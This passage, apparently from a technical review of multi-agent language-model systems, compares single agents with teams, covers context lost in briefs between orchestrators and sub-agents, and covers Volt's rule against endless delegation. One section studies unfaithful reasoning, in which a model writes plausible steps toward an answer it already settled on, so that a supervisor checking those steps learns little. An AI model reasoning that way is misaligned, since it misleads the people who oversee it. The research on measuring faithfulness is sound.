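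With two layers, DeepSeek once answered a question about "special magic numbers" in the text with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which had nothing to do with the text. The question seemed complete enough to answer from memory, with no obvious need to look anything up.

Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on the labelling task by itself and 60.0 with workers. DeepSeek seemed to improve from 0 to 42.1 with workers, but according to Wang's notes, it had found answers without them and written them in the wrong format. The Kimi result suggests that the method loses its advantage as models get better at using long inputs, though the test used inputs of at most 65,536 tokens.

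Adding layers of workers helped GPT-5 find pairs, but going from one layer to three lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on the labelling task from 48 to 32. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen's frequent programming errors, which each new layer can repeat.

Telling the decomposer how to divide a problem can matter more than adding workers. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent alone, 50.6 percent as a recursive language model, and 65.6 percent when it also received hints on how to split the problems. On the computer science problems, the recursive method lowered the score from 40.4 to 11.0 percent without the hints, but raised it to 46.0 percent with them.

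### Fresh contexts and faithful reasoning

Isolation may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic published *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that has already settled on an answer can write plausible steps toward it, so a supervisor who checks those steps learns little.

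The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model wrote subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and combined the answers. To measure faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. They also tested whether irrelevant cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, influenced the model.

Answering each subquestion in a fresh context made the reasoning considerably more faithful but lost some of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning. A worker that sees only a subquestion cannot bias its answer toward a conclusion it hasn't seen, but it also cannot use the rest of the question to interpret an ambiguous subquestion.

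Yang and colleagues' experiment with planted shortcuts is a close successor, since there too an isolated model never saw the answer and so could not copy it. The tests of AOrchestra, delegated web search and recursive language models measured accuracy and cost but not faithfulness, so they don't show whether current models still face this trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, or whether the losses in accuracy came with any benefit to a supervisor.

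### Groups whose members hold different facts

When no one has seen the whole problem, workers have to decide what the others need to know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies this with a method from social psychology. Every member of a group knows the same shared facts, which favour a wrong choice, and each also has facts that nobody else has.

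In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill as the only route. But each agent has little reason to report its fact, which seems minor on its own.

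Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues had screened most of the tasks, keeping only those where GPT-4.1 usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. This ensured that the missing facts mattered, but the groups could still exchange them.

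On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent when every agent had to state all its facts at the start. The agents could use the facts but had not shared them. Accuracy rose to 80 percent with a less demanding procedure, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summarised the evidence before voting. The agents did not need to know which facts were missing.

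In a smaller test on three tasks, asking agents to share everything they knew brought GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7 percent. The gain from discussion fell from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven, though the larger groups had different tasks.

Workers can also report accurately without conveying anything useful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent has only the type of connector a customer ordered and another has only the type that arrived. There are two equally likely types, so each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. Combining these estimates still gives 50 percent, but exchanging the connector types shows whether they match. On 60 tasks of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the specifications gave 60.

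Chu and Shen also tested the problem in which Bob needs one entry from Alice's table. When messages could total only 64 tokens, all 100 answers were correct if Bob asked for the entry first, compared with 74 out of 100 if Alice had to send what she could without knowing which entry he needed. A more compact code that fitted tables of up to 64 entries into one message removed the difference. The smaller Gemma model gained nothing from being able to ask, because it left out the question in 32 of its 50 exchanges.

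### One model against a team with the same budget

Teams often do better than single agents in tests because they use more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of reasoning tokens, which each team split among its members. The questions required chains of facts about the world.

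With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent across models and datasets, while the teams averaged between 33.3 and 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6 percent. The three kinds of team whose members each worked on the full question averaged 42.0 to 42.3 percent, but the two that split the question into steps or subtasks averaged 38.7 and 39.9 percent. Most of the remaining loss therefore seems to come from splitting the question rather than from having several workers.

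Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem, the data processing inequality. Team members' messages derive from the original text, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does. A perfect reader of the whole text can therefore do at least as well as any team. The theorem doesn't cover how well a real model will read the text. The matched budget also left out the tokens each worker read.

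With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the step-by-step team got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

### Missing information and surplus text

A brief can omit what the worker needs or bury it in other text, and most of these tests mix the two effects.

AOrchestra's three briefs come close to measuring the effects of both adding information and removing surplus text. Workers given selected extracts solved four more tasks than those given no background and four more than those given the whole history. However, the decomposer also condensed the extracts, so clearer wording could account for part of either gain.

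The study of delegated web search can't separate the effect of having more information from the effect of having a longer context, because the single agent has both. The single agent's higher accuracy shows only that delegation lost more accuracy through bad briefs and reports than it gained from shorter contexts. Five short lookups may not add enough text to the single agent's context to reduce its accuracy much.

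The evacuation tasks isolate the effect of missing information fairly well. Each has only a handful of short facts, and revealing them all nearly eliminated the errors. The tests of programming agents come closer to isolating the harm from a long context, because the same list was available in the prompt or in a file. OpenCode with GPT-5 scored 20 points higher when the list was in a file, though it also had to process the list differently.

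Tran and Kiela damaged the text in several ways to see when a team would outperform a single agent. Replacing 70 percent of the words with random ones put the team ahead, but deleting the same share did not. They conclude that teams help when misleading material is hard to tell from relevant material. But adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what an overlong brief contains, only narrowed the single agent's lead.

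Letting a model reason at greater length can also reduce the harm. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it misread the entry it needed in 3 of 25 cases. When they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens without changing the message, it got all 25 right. Asking for the entry first also gave 25 correct answers, with a message limit of 64 tokens instead of 256.

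## Context lost at hand-offs in working agent systems

In a controlled test, researchers choose what each brief contains, but in a working system a model writes the briefs as it goes. A bad brief there may go unnoticed until the finished product fails.

Most of these systems are arranged the same way, with a decomposer, called a lead agent or orchestrator, and workers, called sub-agents. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent, Volt, in which each worker starts with its own context, opens files and runs commands there, and returns only its final answer. This leaves the decomposer's context free for planning.

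### A field name that never reached the programmer

Srivastava and colleagues measured one kind of context loss at hand-offs with their benchmark, AppSci-Bench. A decomposer interviews a simulated business user, and a coding worker then builds an AI agent for that user. The worker receives a task and some background as free text. Each call to the worker starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls remain.

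The finished agent must accept documents in an exact format, with the contents in a field called "file_data", a name given in the decomposer's standing instructions. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce an agent that finds policy violations in documents. Its brief mentioned optional files but not the field, and included the line "The document text is whatever is in the input". The worker guessed the field name and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never read the document it was meant to review. It scored 0.37 out of 1, while another build, whose brief included an instruction to decode the "file data", scored 0.50.

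This kind of loss is easy to count because a field name either appears in the code or does not. Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds by seven models for two faults. Either the code never mentioned "file_data", or the agent's replies broke the required format in at least half of the test cases. They then looked through the briefs for the cause:

| Cause | Evidence in the record | Attachment faults | Reply faults |
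|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The decomposer had the name, but no brief contained it | 29 | 0 |
| Question never asked | The decomposer never obtained the name | 0 | 19 |
| Worker's error | The decomposer passed the name on, but the code was still wrong | 2 | 6 |

Hand-off loss therefore affected 9.9 percent of all builds, but 23 percent of the 126 builds that involved attachments. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the 42 compliance-review builds. A task about customer calls used the same field, and only one of its 42 builds lost it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the call task's description repeats the field name, while the compliance task's does not. Decomposers usually passed the name on when it was in the task description, but often dropped it when it was only in their standing instructions. Those instructions also said that the worker "handles implementation details", which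 may have made a field name seem not worth mentioning.

The rate is a lower bound. If the decomposer sent the name only after the worker had written the code, the audit counted the error as the worker's. The audit also checked only field names. A decomposer can leave out a business rule or something the user said, and a program cannot find those omissions by searching the code for a word.

Compliance builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The missing field probably explains only part of this difference, because the two groups came from different mixes of models. Three of the weaker models had 21 of the 29 losses. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field and produced 12 of the 18 compliance builds in the higher-scoring group. Comparing the two Opus 4.8 builds, which scored 0.37 and 0.50, removes differences between models, but they are only one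 pair.

A better comparison for the loss itself comes from three of the models, which also built the same agents in their makers' own coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, where the model that reads the specification file also writes the code. None of those 54 builds failed to read attachments. With a separate decomposer and worker, the same three models lost the field in 8 of 54 builds. Claude Code had looser limits and different tools, but neither is likely to explain a missing name.

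However, keeping everything in one context did not reliably produce better agents. Opus 5 scored higher in Claude Code than with the divided system when it was instructed to test and improve its work (59.1 versus 44.7), but lower without those instructions (51.7 versus 55.7).

Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the worker the specification as a file, so the decomposer no longer has to judge which names matter.

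A file or a fuller brief would not supply information that the decomposer never asked for, because the decomposer doesn't have it either. The best model obtained 65 percent of the requirements from the simulated user, while people obtained 83 percent. When the researchers wrote all the requirements into the task description instead, scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons, though there were too few builds to rule out chance.

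### Decisions that nobody writes down

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in June 2025 that better briefs would not be enough. Its post, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* by Walden Yan, describes a hypothetical user who asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. One worker misreads its subtask and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and the decomposer has to combine the two.

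According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Cognition's principles, copying the user's request into both briefs would not solve this. By the time a system delegates a subtask, the decomposer has opened files, used tools and made choices that affect what the subtask means. Cognition therefore advised builders to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes this principle and a second one, "Actions carry implicit decisions".

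The second principle is the more serious objection to dividing work. Whoever programs the bird also decides how big it is and how the game draws it, probably without telling anyone. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, explains that workers can clash even if each has seen everything the decomposer saw. Workers running at the same time can't see each other's decisions, so they end up with incompatible styles or two versions of the same code. A context share of 1 does not prevent this, because those decisions had not been made when the decomposer wrote the briefs.

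Anthropic published a seemingly opposite account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, on 13 June 2025, a day after Cognition's post. In the system it describes, a decomposer running Claude Opus 4 sends workers running Claude Sonnet 4 to search for different parts of an answer. This team of agents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed using slow, sequential searches, while the team succeeded by dividing the search among workers. A worker looking for one company's board needs little more than the company's name.

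The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about 4 times as many, so the overhead ratio is nearly 4. Anthropic wrote that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The 90.2 percent therefore doesn't measure the effect of division alone. Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same token budget and found no advantage for teams on ordinary multi-hop questions.

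Anthropic also had trouble with briefs. When the decomposer asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The programmer Simon Willison quotes other early errors from the post, including creating 50 workers for a simple query and letting agents distract one another with constant updates. The decomposer could also lose its own plan, so it saves the plan outside its context, which the system cuts off beyond 200,000 tokens.

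The companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic's post describes its design as a poor fit for tasks in which agents must share context, including most coding. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciles the two positions by observing that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that write. This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions. The workers who rated passages of *Hard Feelings* only had to read, but they still needed to know the ending. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* makes a more accurate distinction, based on whether the decisions in different pieces of work depend on one another.

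Nobody knows what fraction of useful tasks need little shared context, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* treats the question as open. The two posts from 2025 can't settle it. Cognition argued from examples, and Anthropic reported one result on its own test. Both companies sell the systems they describe, and neither ran the same coding and research tasks both with and without splitting them among agents.

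### What the two companies did next

Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. It recommends several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material is making a single agent worse, when tasks can run in parallel, and when specialised agents would choose tools better or stay more focused. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) advises teams that still want several agents to start with the simplest design that could work. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's advice to business customers, says to build a strong single agent first and add others only for a demonstrated need. A team that follows this advice can also compare its multi-agent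 system with a strong single agent, a comparison that most published accounts lack.

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) announced that one Devin could split a large task among others, each with "a clean slate" and its own virtual machine. The coordinating Devin can correct a worker mid-task, so its first brief doesn't have to foresee everything. It can also read the full record of what a worker did, which may reveal a problem that the worker's report leaves out, such as a blocked website. The uses Cognition suggests are mostly tasks that divide easily, such as testing each page of an application or replacing one set of icons with another according to a reusable instruction.

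On 22 April, Cognition (2026) acknowledged that it had argued against multi-agent systems ten months earlier and said that the landscape had changed. It still held to its earlier argument, but wrote that "a narrower class works", in which extra agents contribute intelligence while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning roughly that the agents do not make competing changes to the code at the same time.

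Cognition deliberately withholds the conversation behind the code from the agent that reviews it. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the reviewer receives only the changes and looks up whatever other code it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and 58 percent of those bugs are severe. Cognition believes that a short context makes the reviewer more accurate than an agent that has been working for hours. The reviewer can also question an insecure design that the user requested, because the request isn't in its context.

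Some of the reviewer's complaints will be wrong for the same reason, so Devin, which has the user's instructions, filters the complaints before acting on them. Cognition's figures show that the review finds bugs, but they include no comparison with a reviewer that has read the whole conversation, so they don't show that isolation helps.

Cognition took the opposite approach for a small, cheap model that asks a larger one for help. The small model might leave an important file out of a brief because it had overlooked the file, so Cognition sent the larger model a copy of the small model's entire context with a broad question, such as "what should I do?" This worked fairly well. If the larger model sees that the file was never opened, it should tell the small one to read it and ask again. However, the first small model Cognition tried was not good enough at judging when to ask.

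ZenML's summary lists two problems that Cognition has not solved. One is how to pass on context without overwhelming the worker that receives it. The other is how a worker can report a discovery that should change what the other workers are doing, such as news that a company has sold the division they are all writing about.

### Keeping the background in a shared document

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) divided a project in theoretical physics much further. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, a team of agents proved a theorem about matrix-product states, which describe chains of quantum particles. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The core of the result is about 62,000 lines across 233 files and cost an estimated $5,548 in model use. No single agent session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing code,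 the unfinished proof and the intended theorem together, so an orchestrator gave sub-agents limited tasks.

A 150-page "blueprint" and a persistent memory kept the common background outside any one agent's context. The blueprint states the definitions and theorems in readable mathematics and links them to the code. The memory carried corrected conventions and rejected proof routes from one session to the next. Rejected routes are easy to leave out of a brief because the current code contains no trace of them, and a worker who hasn't heard of one may try it again.

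Lean can check a lemma without any information about what it is for. This makes proofs seem ideal for splitting into small pieces, but the check doesn't show whether a lemma covers the intended cases. Early in the project, the agents assumed that an operator met two conditions at once. A mathematician can arrange for either condition to hold, but usually not both. The proofs were correct and the theorem was true, but it covered far fewer cases than Lu and colleagues intended. By the time they corrected the assumption, many later lemmas depended on it, and the agents had to reorganise much of the work.

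A reviewer could check each of those proofs with almost no context, but had to know the intended theorem to notice that they proved the wrong statement. A supervisor could therefore have approved every step and still missed the mistake, which matters to anyone who splits work into small pieces to make it easier to supervise. Lu and colleagues found such errors in six rounds of reviewing the blueprint, and told the agents which statement was wrong but not how to repair it. The system also has an automated reviewer that compares the Lean statements with the blueprint and checks that they assume no more than the source papers do.

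The blueprint also needed maintenance. After repeated edits, some of its text no longer matched the code, even where the code was right, and a worker relying on that text would have started with wrong information. Lu and colleagues added steps to keep the two aligned. They describe only one project, so their account doesn't show how much worse the agents would have done without the blueprint, or whether a shorter one would have been enough.

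### Refusing to pass on the whole task

A decomposer can also write a brief that includes all the context but doesn't divide the task. An agent with a difficult task may create a worker and give it the same task in the same words. That worker may do the same, and the chain can continue without any agent starting the work.

Ehrlich and Blackman built a rule into Volt that prevents a worker from handing over its whole task. When a worker wants to create another worker, it must state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the program refuses the request and returns an instruction to do the work directly. Suppose a worker has to update five files. It must keep at least one, so it can hand over at most four. The next worker can hand over at most three, and if the chain reaches a fifth worker, that worker has one file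 and must update it.

The rule does not apply to the top agent, which can pass on the whole task only once, or to read-only workers that can't create other workers. It also does not apply to an agent that splits its task into independent pieces to run in parallel.

Ehrlich and Blackman say the rule guarantees that every chain of delegation ends, but this depends on what counts as keeping some of the work. A worker could offer to keep only the final check and hand over everything else, and the next worker could do the same. They observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they report no trial with the rule switched off. The evaluation also used a labelling and counting task, which Volt handles mainly with a separate tool that sends each item to its own model call. Volt scored 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, and Ehrlich and Blackman attribute the difference to that tool.

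Other systems limit the number of levels. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents allows only one level of delegation, according to *Claude Managed Agents X* (Hightower, 2026). This prevents endless chains, but it also rules out the repeated splitting that factored cognition depends on.

Volt's rule makes each task smaller but doesn't necessarily reduce the background a worker needs, since updating one file may require as much background as updating five. Volt handles background separately, by replacing old messages with summaries while keeping the originals. The program attaches an identifier to each summary, so the link to the exact wording doesn't depend on a model copying it. A worker can use the identifier to recover a detail that the summary dropped, such as "file_data", but Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will do so.
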